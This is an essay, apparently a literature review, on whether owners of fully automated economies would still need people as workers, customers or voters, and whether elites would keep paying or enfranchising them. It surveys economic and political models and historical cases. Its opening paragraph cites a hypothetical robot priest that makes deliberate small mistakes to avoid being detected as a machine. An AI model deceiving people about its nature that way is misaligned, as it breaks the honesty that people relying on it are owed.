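Customers may find it hard to tell humans from machines. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest and makes small deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. This is less of a problem at a concert, where the customer can see the performer, than in counselling by text message, but a robot with a convincing body would make it a problem at concerts too. Human counsellors would also lose business if customers suspected all counsellors of being machines.

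The preference for human workers may also weaken as AI outperforms them by a wider margin. Restrepo asks whether someone with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if an AI emulated the best therapists in the world, was always available and never got tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and most parents clearly would not. He concludes that enough computing power can make up for any advantage people have, so human therapists and doctors would keep their jobs only where the machines were too expensive.

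This is convincing for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get better, but less so where the customer is paying for the person. Computers have been beating the world's best chess players since 1997, and people still pay to watch humans play. But when films acquired recorded sound in the late 1920s, thousands of American cinema musicians lost their jobs. Their union ran newspaper advertisements showing robots playing instruments and asked audiences to demand live music, but cinemagoers accepted the recordings. Live music survived, chiefly as something people went out specially to hear, but it no longer gave steady work to a small orchestra in every town.

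The condition about income is the biggest problem for the claim that *owners* would need people. In *The benevolence of the butcher*, 10,000 people own all the machines. About 3.6 billion people work today, so if the owners were the only customers, each would have to employ some 360,000 people to keep everyone in work. A year has 525,600 minutes, so even an owner who never slept could give each employee only about a minute and a half a year. Some owners might hire crowds of extras or have cathedrals built by hand, but personal service alone could not employ so many people.

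If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and the owners spent 1 percent of its output on work done by people, that spending would roughly equal everything the world produces now, or more than $15,000 a year for each person alive. Wages would be good even though labour's share of output would be tiny. But this requires owners to want more human work as they get richer. If 10,000 owners each wanted 20 servants however rich they became, there would be only 200,000 jobs, and billions of applicants would bid the pay down.

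Human services could employ far more people if ordinary people had money to spend. They could teach one another's children, cut one another's hair and go to one another's plays. But if their wages came only from such work, they would be passing the same money around, and they would need some other income, such as dividends or a basic income, to buy food and energy from the owners. Human services are therefore a better argument that people would have work after redistribution than that redistribution is unnecessary.

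### Workers' share of American income

American workers are already getting a smaller share of what they help to produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. This measure covers about three-quarters of GDP and leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and households. For the whole economy, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employee pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income and corporate profits at a record share.

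These figures show that growth can favour owners over workers, but they provide little evidence about AI. Popular Information reports that the business share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and Fortune (2026) reports an average of 55.6 percent for this decade up to January 2026. Most of the fall therefore came before companies could use AI agents. An August 2026 report carried by GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

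Pay can rise even as workers' share falls. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose by 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. Hours worked rose slightly, so companies were not cutting labor overall. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would take about 130 years to reach zero. Drago and Laine's theory requires a much faster fall, and the clearest early sign of one would be real pay falling across many occupations at once while output grew quickly.

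The split of income between wages and capital still matters for who gets rich. Growiec and colleagues note that everyone has one brain, which limits how unequal income from work can be, but there is no limit to how much capital one person can own. They report American Gini scores, a measure of inequality, of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As income moves from wages to capital, its distribution will look more like that of shares. They conclude that only policies that spread capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality much under full automation.

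### Who will buy the products?

The usual reply is that owners would still need customers even if they didn't need workers. A company that replaces its staff with machines saves money, but if every company does so, nobody will have wages to spend on what the machines produce. On this view, owners would have to support a basic income to stay in business.

Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy that the economy needs workers to buy its output. Somebody or something has to use everything the economy produces, but it need not be workers. One owner can make aircraft and sell them to another who makes medicines. Machines can also produce the inputs for more machines, so that data centers replace farms and the economy grows without feeding more people. In Carvalho's example, a family that makes cars stops selling anything because its robots make what it wants.

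The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued that in an economy without government or foreign trade, where workers spend all they earn, profits equal what owners spend on consumption and investment. If owners spend 30 on consumption and 20 on new machines, and workers earn and spend 100, companies sell 150 of goods, pay 100 in wages and make a profit of 50. If machines replace all the workers and owners spend the same amount, companies sell 50 of goods, pay no wages and still make 50, because the workers' spending had only returned their wages to the companies.

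Henry Ford is the usual example of an owner who needed his workers as customers. In 1914 he raised pay to $5 a day, roughly double what most of them had earned, supposedly so that they could buy his cars. The raise came to about $800 a year for a full-time worker. Even if a worker had spent all of it on Fords, the company's profit on those cars would have been less than the raise, because the cars cost money to make. Ford gained mainly because far fewer workers quit, a (benefit) that would not apply to machines. The year before, he had needed to hire several times as many people as he employed at any one time.

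But the fallacy contains some truth, because some owners would, for some time, have a selfish reason to want other people to have money. Total profits in Kalecki's account can stay the same while particular owners are ruined. A company that sells school shoes can't quickly switch to selling yachts, and its owners would lose heavily if parents lost their incomes. If frightened owners then stopped buying machines, total profits would fall as well.

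### Owners who decide how much to tax themselves

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, asks when that reason would be strong enough to produce a basic income. In his model, "oligarchs" have all the political power and care only about profit, so they redistribute income only when it serves their own interests.

In the model, goods are ranked from basic necessities to luxuries, and everyone buys one unit of each in that order until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method that uses a lot of unskilled labour. For each good, a single oligarch also owns a new method that uses less unskilled labour but needs the same number of skilled workers however much is produced. The new method is therefore profitable only if enough people buy the good. The oligarch charges as much as the old method would cost, since a higher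 price would let other producers in.

Before AI, skilled workers form a middle class that can afford goods beyond necessities. AI then replaces these workers, which saves the oligarchs their salaries but eliminates the middle class. Makers of necessities gain because their costs fall and everyone still buys from them, while makers of goods that only the middle class could afford lose their market.

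The oligarchs can respond by taxing profits to pay everyone a basic income, or by blocking AI so that companies have to keep employing skilled workers. Saint-Paul calls the second policy "post-Fordism".

Suppose AI is in use and each person earns 10 from unskilled work. A good costs 1 to make by the old method and 0.5 by the new one. Every good sells for 1, so its maker makes a profit of 0.5 per customer. The table gives the results per person.

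| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods bought | Total profit before tax | Total profit after tax | After-tax profit on each good sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| One third | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0.33 |
| One half | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.25 |

A tax of one third on the original profit of 5 would raise only 1.67. The basic income is larger than that because people spend it on further goods, whose makers earn profits and pay tax too. Saint-Paul gives the number of goods that people can buy as

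*j* = *l* / (*c*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *τ*) + *c*<sub>N</sub>*τ*),

where *l* is income from unskilled work, *c*<sub>O</sub> and *c*<sub>N</sub> are the old and new unit costs, and *τ* is the tax rate. With a tax of one third, this is 10 divided by five-sixths, which is 12.

The tax creates customers, but it costs the oligarchs more than it earns them. At a tax rate of one third, they pay out 2, people spend it on two more goods, and the makers of those goods earn 1 before tax, so the oligarchs as a group lose 1. In *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy*, a set of slides for the paper, Saint-Paul (2024) gives the general rule that a dollar given to the people can't generate more than a dollar of extra profit.

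### One decisive owner or many lobbyists

Whether the oligarchs adopt a basic income depends on how they make decisions. Saint-Paul first lets a single oligarch set policy. Without a tax, the maker of good 12 would have no customers. A tax of one third would give people just enough to buy good 12, and its maker would earn 0.33. A tax of one half would also let them buy it, but its maker would earn only 0.25, so this oligarch chooses one third. The maker of good 5 chooses no tax because everyone already buys good 5.

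The maker of good 12 wants a basic income because other owners pay for most of it. This owner contributes only a twelfth of the money, about 0.17 of the 2 that each person receives. This is closer to having rivals fund one's customers' purchases than to Ford paying his own workers.

If the government could not collect that much tax, the same owner might prefer to block AI. With a maximum tax of one quarter, people could afford only 11.4 goods, and the maker of good 12 would sell nothing. Keeping skilled workers in unnecessary jobs would at least preserve some customers. In the model with two skill levels, Saint-Paul proves that a decisive owner prefers AI with a basic income whenever the government can collect enough tax. With many skill levels, he proves this only for some owners, but he found no exceptions in numerical simulations. He adds that blocking AI may be easier to enforce than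 a profit tax that owners try to avoid, because a company that needs skilled workers has to pay them or produce nothing.

Saint-Paul then lets the oligarchs bid for policy. Each offers the policymaker money for particular decisions, and the policymaker takes whatever pays best. Compared with no tax, a tax of one third costs the makers of the first 10 goods 1.67 in total and earns the makers of the next two 0.67, so the makers of necessities can outbid the others. The same is true of every positive tax rate, so the basic income falls to zero.

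The makers of necessities also pay to have AI allowed if they expect taxes to stay low. If popular pressure made high taxes inevitable once AI arrived, they would rather block it, because the taxes would cost them more than the skilled workers do. A credible promise of redistribution could therefore turn some of the most powerful owners against automation. Saint-Paul finds that lobbyists might also block AI if owners value staying in business for its own sake. More companies survive when there is a middle class, so their owners would pay to keep it.

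Modern share ownership makes the lobbying result more likely. In the model each oligarch owns one product, but a rich investor today may hold shares in supermarkets, phone makers and airlines. Such an investor cares about total profit after tax, which is highest with no basic income, and lacks the single-product owner's strong reason to want customers. A founder whose fortune is mostly in one consumer business would therefore be more likely to support a basic income than an investor who had spread the same fortune across the market.

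### Customers who have nothing to sell

Saint-Paul's model doesn't describe full automation, because AI replaces only skilled staff. Both methods of production still use unskilled labour, which earns a wage. If income from unskilled work were zero, people would buy nothing, profits would be zero, and there would be nothing to tax. The model fits a period in which AI has replaced office workers but robots are still scarce.

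The owners in the model, the oligarchs, also need workers to make their luxuries. With no tax, 5 of each person's 10 units of labour go into goods that ordinary people buy, and the other 5 go into luxuries that the oligarchs buy with their profits. With a tax of one third, the split becomes 6 and 4. The oligarchs want customers because customers' money lets them hire people to make these luxuries.

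Labour-replacing AI removes that motive. Suppose an owner's machines make 100 units of goods a year, and the owner gives other people enough money to buy 10 of them. When they buy the goods, the owner gets the money back but has 90 units left, the same as if the owner had given away 10 units. The sales would count as revenue in the company's accounts but would not make the owner any richer.

Under full automation, then, an owner would gain from customers only if those customers had something the machines could not make. A farmer with a field beside a power station could sell or rent the land to a data centre, and the owner of a copper deposit could sell the copper. Most people have nothing like this to sell, and those who sold their land would have less to bargain with afterwards.

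## Why past elites gave up income and power

Owners of fully automated companies would gain little from other people as workers or customers. But past elites had other reasons to give people money and votes. After Britain's Reform Act of 1832, about 813,000 people could vote and 23 million could not. By 1928 nearly every adult could vote, and taxes had risen from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, according to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Rich men dominated the parliaments that passed the first of these reforms. Whether future elites would do anything similar depends partly on why those men did it.

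### Why frightened elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson think rich men let the poor vote, even though poor voters could use their votes to tax the rich, because they wanted to prevent a revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1832, told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. Britain had recently been through the Luddite riots, the Peterloo Massacre and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. When Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote again in the 1850s, most MPs saw no need. They agreed in 1867, after a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park.

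Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, of which workers earn 50. If the workers revolt, they will take everything, but the fighting will destroy 40 and leave them with 60. The elite can prevent the revolt by giving them another 10. It can also put the revolt down by force, and whatever it must spend or lose to do so is the cost of repression. If that cost is 15, giving workers the 10 is cheaper.

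This explains why an elite would give workers money, but not why it would give them the vote. The elite could instead keep power and promise to pay 10 every year, but workers would have no reason to believe the promise. They may be ready to fight this year because of a recession or a lost war. If they can't organise next year, the elite would have no reason to keep paying.

Suppose a revolt is possible only one year in ten, and the elite can hand over at most 20 in any year. The elite pays only when it fears a revolt, so workers who accept payment can expect an average of about 2 a year. A successful revolt would give them an extra 10 every year, so patient workers will revolt. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the elite would like to make a binding promise but can't while it keeps the power to break it. Giving workers the vote solves the problem, because a poor majority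 can set taxes every year and collect the 20 whether or not the elite is afraid.

Elites are therefore less likely to extend the vote when workers are a constant threat. If a revolt is possible nine years in ten, workers can expect up to 18 a year without the vote and have little reason to fight for it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its parliament still could not appoint ministers. Similarly, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared that communism would spread from China and gave farmland to peasants around 1950, but neither country became a democracy until decades later.

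Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that a change in moral values explains why poor men got the vote, since Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most elites acted on them. They make an exception for women. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but nobody thought they would overthrow the state. Giving women the vote moved little money from rich to poor, so elites could follow their consciences without losing much. In the notation of the earlier sections, *C* was small enough for modest goodwill to outweigh it. If AI made it very cheap for owners to give everyone a decent income, doing so might resemble giving the vote to women more than giving it to poor men.

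### What a revolt could win once machines do the work

Now suppose labour-replacing AI raises the country's income to 300 and cuts wages to zero. A successful revolt would again destroy two-fifths of everything, leaving people with 180. Repression costs 20. The elite's choice then depends on how likely a revolt is to succeed.

| Economy | Income | Wages | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected gain from revolt | Cost of repression | What the elite does |
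|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | Certain | 10 | 15 | Pays 10 |
| With AI | 300 | 0 | Certain | 180 | 20 | Represses |
| With AI | 300 | 0 | 5 percent | 9 | 20 | Pays 9 |
| With AI | 300 | 0 | None | 0 | 20 | Pays nothing |

A successful revolt would now win people 180, up from 10, because inequality has grown, but machine soldiers may lower the odds of success. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the elite would rather pay people 9, their expected gain from revolt, than run a 5 percent risk of losing all 300. It keeps paying until the chance reaches one in nine, when the expected gain equals the cost of repression, 20. Above that, it represses people and pays them nothing. The threat of revolt can therefore never get people more than the cost of repressing them, however much the elite stands to lose. If AI cut that cost from 20 to 2, the most they could get would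 be less than 1 percent of the elite's income.

People who were certain to win a revolt might gladly settle for 15, and the elite would save 5 by paying it. But the elite could not trust them, because the people had no way to make a binding promise to stay quiet. They could take the money and then win 180 by revolting.

The table assumes that rebels lose nothing if they fail, which is most plausible for people who have nothing. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that revolts are most likely when people give up little by joining them, as in recessions. Someone with no wage gives up even less. An elite could give people something to lose by paying a small allowance and stopping it for anyone who joined a revolt. If rebels lost the equivalent of 10 whenever they failed, a revolt with a 5 percent chance of success would no longer be worth attempting, and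 the elite could cut the payment.

It is also unclear what rebels could seize. Acemoglu and Robinson note that human skills are harder to take from people than other assets are. Rebels can occupy a data centre but cannot confiscate a surgeon's training, so they might gain more from a revolt in an economy where machines do everything. But owners might be able to lock the machines remotely or make them self-destruct, which would bring the 180 close to zero.

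Carvalho draws the pessimistic conclusion from this theory. Unrest used to threaten elites' factories as well as their safety, but an elite with automated factories could endure a long rebellion that didn't reach them.

The vote would be even harder to win than a transfer. Acemoglu and Robinson left repression out of their 2000 model but added it in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. In the example where a revolt is possible one year in ten, the vote costs the elite 20 every year, while repression costs 15 each time, or an average of 1.5 a year. The elite would therefore choose repression unless it had other costs or might fail. In the book, elites in very unequal societies are especially inclined to repress because they would lose so much under democracy. An economy in which a few people own all the machines would be about as unequal as possible.

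Even if elites extended the vote, people might gain little from it. In the 2000 model, the rich escape high taxes by moving their capital from the market into home production, which the government cannot tax. Suppose some capital earns $10 in the market and $6 at home. The government can take at most 40 percent, because at any higher rate the owner would earn more at home. If household robots raised home earnings to $9, the highest workable tax would fall to 10 percent. Carvalho's self-sufficient family would be an extreme case of this. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that revolutions are harder to prevent when democracy offers the poor little.

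### Rulers who profit from productive subjects

A ruler who fears nobody may still want healthy and educated subjects because they produce more. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why most of the people taxed heavily by Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, seem to have preferred him to the bandits who robbed them and moved on. Olson argued that a bandit who is passing through takes everything, while one who plans to stay leaves people enough to give them a reason to produce more. The "stationary bandit" also keeps out other thieves, much as a rancher protects his cattle and gives them water.

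McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Suppose a ruler takes a share *s* of everything the country produces. Spending another dollar on public goods benefits the ruler only through the extra output, so the ruler keeps spending until

*s* × (extra output from the last dollar) = 1.

A ruler who takes one-third of the country's output gains from spending a dollar only if it raises output by more than $3. A clinic that costs $1 million and raises output by $4 million brings the ruler $1.33 million, so the ruler builds it. A school that costs the same but raises output by $2 million brings in only $0.67 million, so the ruler doesn't build it, even though the country as a whole would gain.

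Labour-replacing AI would reduce the extra output from both the clinic and the school to roughly zero, so the ruler would build neither, even with a share of 100 percent. Such a ruler would invest heavily in power stations, ports and anything else that made machines more productive. People would benefit only by accident, for example if they could use the same roads. Of these theories, this one gives the incentive version the strongest support, because the ruler cares only about revenue both before and after AI.

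People would also lose a form of resistance that doesn't involve violence. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, writes output as

*Y* = *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *P*<sup>1−*a*</sup>,

where *L* is labour, *P* is public capital such as roads and schools, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. People decide how much to work after they see the tax rate. If they stop working, *L* is zero and so is output, which limits how much even a completely selfish king can take. McGuire finds that a king may actually invest more in public capital than a kinder government would, to make up for some of the output that his taxes destroy. With machines in place of *L*, he would have no reason to care how people responded to his taxes.

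But being productive has not always made people better off. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) models a lawless society in which half the people produce goods and the other half rob them. In a society of 100 people, total output is 25 units and each person ends up with a quarter of a unit. A single ruler with hired guards then abolishes banditry. Output rises to 40, the ruler takes all 15 extra units, and everyone else still gets a quarter of a unit. If the ruler is also harder to resist than the bandits were, each producer ends up with about 40 percent less than before. Machine police could put people in this position years before AI replaced their labour, since a ruler could use the police to make people work and take more of what they made.

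In McGuire and Olson's model, public goods only raise output. A set of economics lecture notes, *Public production goods and excess tax burden*, points this out and changes the model so that people also enjoy public goods directly. A ruler who likes clean air would then pay for some of it even if it did not raise output. This change puts the degradation critique in mathematical form. The ruler now has a reason to pay for clean air over the palace, but has one to pay for a clinic in a distant province only if what happens there affects the ruler.

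In the same model, a majority that earns market income taxes less than an autocrat would. Suppose the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third, and at that rate the last dollar of tax reduces national income by $3. An autocrat loses $1 of tax on the lost income, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earns a third of the country's market income loses that dollar and another $1 of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority that earns enough in the market takes nothing from the minority. If AI eliminated the majority's wages, selfish voters would have no earnings to protect and would tax owners as heavily as an autocrat would. Owners would then have a much stronger motive to get rid of elections. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argue that redistribution gives the rich a reason to back a coup, and that democracy is less secure in very unequal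 societies.

### Drains instead of favours

Some members of an elite may gain by sharing power even if nobody threatens them. At the start of the nineteenth century, some English constituencies had as few as 100 voters, while Manchester had no MP of its own. Politicians won elections by handing out jobs, contracts and bribes. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that much of the elite was tired of this and wanted politicians to provide public goods instead.

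Suppose 100 rich men have the vote and the government has £100 to spend. Sixty of them always support the same party, so politicians compete for the other 40. They can offer these swing voters £2.50 each in favours, or spend the money on drains that are worth £1.50 to each person. The swing voters prefer the favours, and the 60 loyal voters get nothing. If the vote is extended to another 100 people who divide in the same way, there are 80 swing voters and the favours are worth only £1.25 each. Drains now win more votes. The 40 original swing voters are worse off, but the 60 original loyal voters gain £1.50 each, so a majority of the original voters would choose to extend the vote.

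Lizzeri and Persico argue that British spending fits this account. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Life expectancy in large provincial cities had fallen to 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure, and the voting middle classes lived in those cities too. Politicians also seem to have bought fewer votes. Before 1832, a man who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig at the next election as Tory again, but after 1832 voters increasingly stuck to one party.

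Spending on the poor, by contrast, peaked at 2 percent of GDP in 1820 and was below 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. That is hard to explain if the elite extended the vote in 1832 mainly to buy off the poor. Fear of revolution looks more important later, since pensions and unemployment insurance arrived between 1906 and 1914, after most working men had gained the vote. Historians also disagree about how dangerous the British crowds were. When a huge demonstration by the Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, came to nothing in April 1848, Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear and the wish for better government may both have played a part.

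Of these theories, Lizzeri and Persico's most directly contradicts the incentive version, because the elite extends the vote without needing anyone's labour or fearing anyone's anger. But it explains why elites would fund drains much better than why they would fund incomes. A member of the elite catches fewer diseases if a poor neighbour has clean water, but gains much less if the neighbour has a pension. People without wages could therefore have good sewers and still be unable to buy food. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrial employers may also have wanted public schools because they needed educated workers, a need that AI would reduce.

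New voters without wages might not choose the drains either. In the example, everyone values drains at £1.50, but a hungry person would probably rather have £1.25 in food. If enough voters felt that way, politicians would offer cash, and the original elite would foresee this and be less willing to extend the vote. In countries where everyone already votes, though, the theory gives some rich people a reason to keep universal suffrage. If only owners could vote, politicians might go back to competing for a few of them with contracts and favours, and the other owners would pay for these.

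### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow assume that every ruler wants to stay in office and needs some people's support to do it. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy the coalition may be about half of the voters, while a military dictator may need only a few generals.

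A ruler with a budget of 1,000 can give 100 each to ten generals, but only 0.1 each to 10,000 supporters. If the same budget could buy a water supply worth 1 to everyone in the country, a ruler who depends on the ten generals would do better to pay them, while a ruler who depends on the 10,000 supporters would do better to build the water supply. The public therefore benefits when a ruler needs many supporters, even if the ruler cares nothing about the public.

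Supporters also need to be hard to replace. If a dictator could pick ten new generals from a million party members, each general would know that a rival who took over would probably drop him, so he would stay loyal for much less than 100. The dictator could keep the difference.

A favourite example of Bueno de Mesquita's is Leopold II, who ruled two countries very differently, though his character was presumably the same in both. As king of the Belgians he depended on a parliament, and during his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave nearly all men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as if it were his private property. There he depended mainly on agents and soldiers, who took hostages and killed people to make villages collect rubber.

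The Congo also counts against the assumption, shared by many writers on AI, that rulers look after people whose work they need. Leopold had no one else to collect the rubber, and he used terror to make the Congolese do it. Being needed helps workers only if they can refuse to work and survive the refusal. Losing their economic value would therefore harm people most in countries with free labour and strong unions, and less where they had never been able to bargain with it.

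In selectorate theory, AI matters to the extent that it changes the size of the coalition. An elected government would need as many votes as before, and politicians who threaten pensions already tend to regret it, even though the recipients neither work nor are likely to revolt. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues point out in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* that votes do not always bring transfers. Rich people may capture a democracy, or its policies may suit the middle class better than the poor.

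A dictator's coalition could shrink a great deal, because machines could replace the soldiers, police and tax collectors he must now pay and keep loyal. A handful of engineers who could switch off the army would have to be in the coalition, and he would pay them very well. If the machines obeyed only him, he might need nobody. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that no ruler can govern alone, so their theory doesn't cover this case, but its logic suggests that such a dictator would have no political reason to provide for anyone.

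### New fortunes and old governments

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy often begins with a conflict between an old elite that controls the state and a new one that is getting rich outside it. Merchants and manufacturers worry that the king or the landowners will seize their property or tax it at will, so they demand a parliament that can prevent this. Ansell and Samuels find that countries with unequal incomes, which often result from new industries, have been more likely to become democratic, while unequal ownership of land has made democracy less likely.

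The reform of 1832 fits this account well, since it gave the vote to much of the urban middle class and left out most workers. The reform of 1867 fits less well, because Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that the British middle class wanted workers to vote. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

Politicians might also have extended the vote to win more supporters than their rivals. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli opposed a modest reform in 1866, then passed a more radical one in 1867. But his reform increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and he lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was coming and wanted to limit the damage to themselves.

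Like the manufacturers in Ansell and Samuels's account, the founders of AI companies have large new fortunes, and a government could seize their companies. Borretti expects this to happen in a serious war. The founders so have a selfish reason to want independent courts and a legislature that controls the army, but they could have both without giving everyone the vote. When English barons forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215, most of its protections covered only free men, and much of the population was unfree.

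Ansell and Samuels think new elites have usually feared the state more than they feared the poor. This may not hold once most people have no wages. If voters could tax owners as heavily as possible without losing anything themselves, a founder might see a friendly autocrat as the smaller risk. The founder would then prefer democracy only if the autocrat seemed likely to take everything, or if the founder needed many allies against him.

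### Whether people could keep the vote

Past elites gave up income and power partly because they feared revolt and wanted productive subjects. AI could remove both motives, which supports the claim that elites would stop paying people. Elites might still want sewers, but they could fund those without giving anyone an income. They would still need supporters as long as elections decide who governs. The new rich might still need protection, but this would give them a reason to pay people only if they wanted voters as allies. Much therefore depends on whether a ruler could stay in power without the cooperation of large numbers of people.

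In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites who extend the vote can never take it back. They justify this by saying that it is hard to exclude people again once political parties exist. Much of that difficulty comes from the trouble excluded people can cause. Machines that could put down a revolt could also protect a government that had cancelled an election.

The revolution of 1848 in France brought in universal male suffrage. In 1850, after the army had crushed the Paris workers, the legislature took the vote away from 2.8 million men, as we would expect if elites had granted it out of fear. The next year Louis Bonaparte staged a coup, which French businessmen welcomed, and restored the vote to everyone who had lost it because he wanted popular backing against the politicians. For years afterward, he allowed voters very little choice in how they voted.

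In today's democracies, an elite would need a lot of help to do the same. Officials would have to close the polling stations, and police and soldiers would have to deal with the protests. If AI replaces office workers first, there may be years when many people have lost their wages but governments still depend on human police and soldiers. People could still threaten to revolt during those years, but everyone would know the threat was temporary.

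Elites could most easily respond to such a threat with money, perhaps a generous basic income. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, people should not accept money alone, because elites could stop paying once they had machine soldiers. People would do better to demand something elites could not easily take back, such as a share of control over the machines.

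## Whether poverty and inequality still threaten rulers

Elites who fear a revolt have a reason to share money or voting rights, at least until machines make repression easy. The strength of that reason depends on whether poverty and inequality lead people to revolt, and whether people could still win against a government with AI.

### Unequal countries and unequal groups

Alesina and Perotti (1996), in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment*, compared 71 countries between 1960 and 1985. They built an index of political unrest and estimated two equations together, one for unrest and one for investment, because unrest may scare off investors and low investment may cause unrest. Countries with more unequal incomes had more unrest, and countries with more unrest invested less.

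If they are right, inequality harms owners even when no revolt succeeds. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, and a comparison of 71 countries cannot rule out all of those differences as explanations. Economists also dispute whether instability reduces investment, since investment in developing countries tended to rise after periods of instability between 1960 and 1995.

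Research on civil war has found less evidence that inequality threatens rulers. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) describes two influential studies, one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and one by James Fearon and David Laitin. Both measured inequality between individuals with the Gini index, and neither found a reliable link with the outbreak of war. Collier and Hoeffler argued that every society has people with grievances, so grievances can't explain why only some societies have wars. On this view, the difference is opportunity, such as a weak government or remote terrain where rebels can hide. These results need not contradict Alesina and Perotti's, because their index included milder kinds of unrest.

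Cederman and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had measured the wrong kind of inequality. People fight civil wars in groups, so it may matter more whether one ethnic group is poorer than the others. They combined a map of where about 450 ethnic groups live with a map of economic output to work out how rich each group was compared with its country's average. Then they checked which groups entered civil wars between 1991 and 2005.

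Poor groups and rich groups both fought more often than groups near the average. The estimates imply that a group half as rich as the average had about three times the odds of entering a war in a given year as a group just below the average. Being twice as rich as the average had a similar effect. The risk was still small. Among groups of at least half a million people, war broke out 42 times in 3,967 group-years, or about once a century for a typical group.

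With so few wars, a handful of cases could change the results. Leaving out extreme groups, such as the Chechens in Russia, weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also came from wars over territory, not wars over who governs the country. This is a bigger problem for the argument about AI, because an underclass that lives in every city has no region of its own that could secede.

*Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) likewise argues that the Gini index misses political exclusion and inequality between groups. It is hard to say which kind of inequality AI would produce. People without jobs would not share a language or a homeland, which help ethnic groups to organise. But if the owners lived in a few rich regions, everyone elsewhere might come to see themselves as a group. The result for rich groups also suggests that a region full of AI companies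 might try to secede from a country that taxed it heavily.

### Threshing machines and the vote

The Swing riots of 1830 are the closest historical test of how people respond when machines take their work. English farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five. The riots began in Kent that August and spread to 45 counties.

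Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without. That gap could misstate the machines' effect on riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed ready to riot, or because some other factor may have led to both machines and unrest.

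To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. The machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore had more machines for a reason unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes had more riots in 1830, though they had been no more restless before the machines spread.

By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, versus fewer than 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and a single machine caused closer to 0.7 riots. That would still be a large effect, since the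 average parish had 0.3 riots.

The link between machines and riots was strongest where labourers had few alternatives. In parishes near manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work, it was a third as strong as in parishes far from them. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. If AI replaced labour, no town would be hiring and few people would have land to live off, so we should expect more unrest than earlier inventions caused, unless somebody compensated the people who lost their jobs. England had poor relief in 1830, but it did not prevent the riots.

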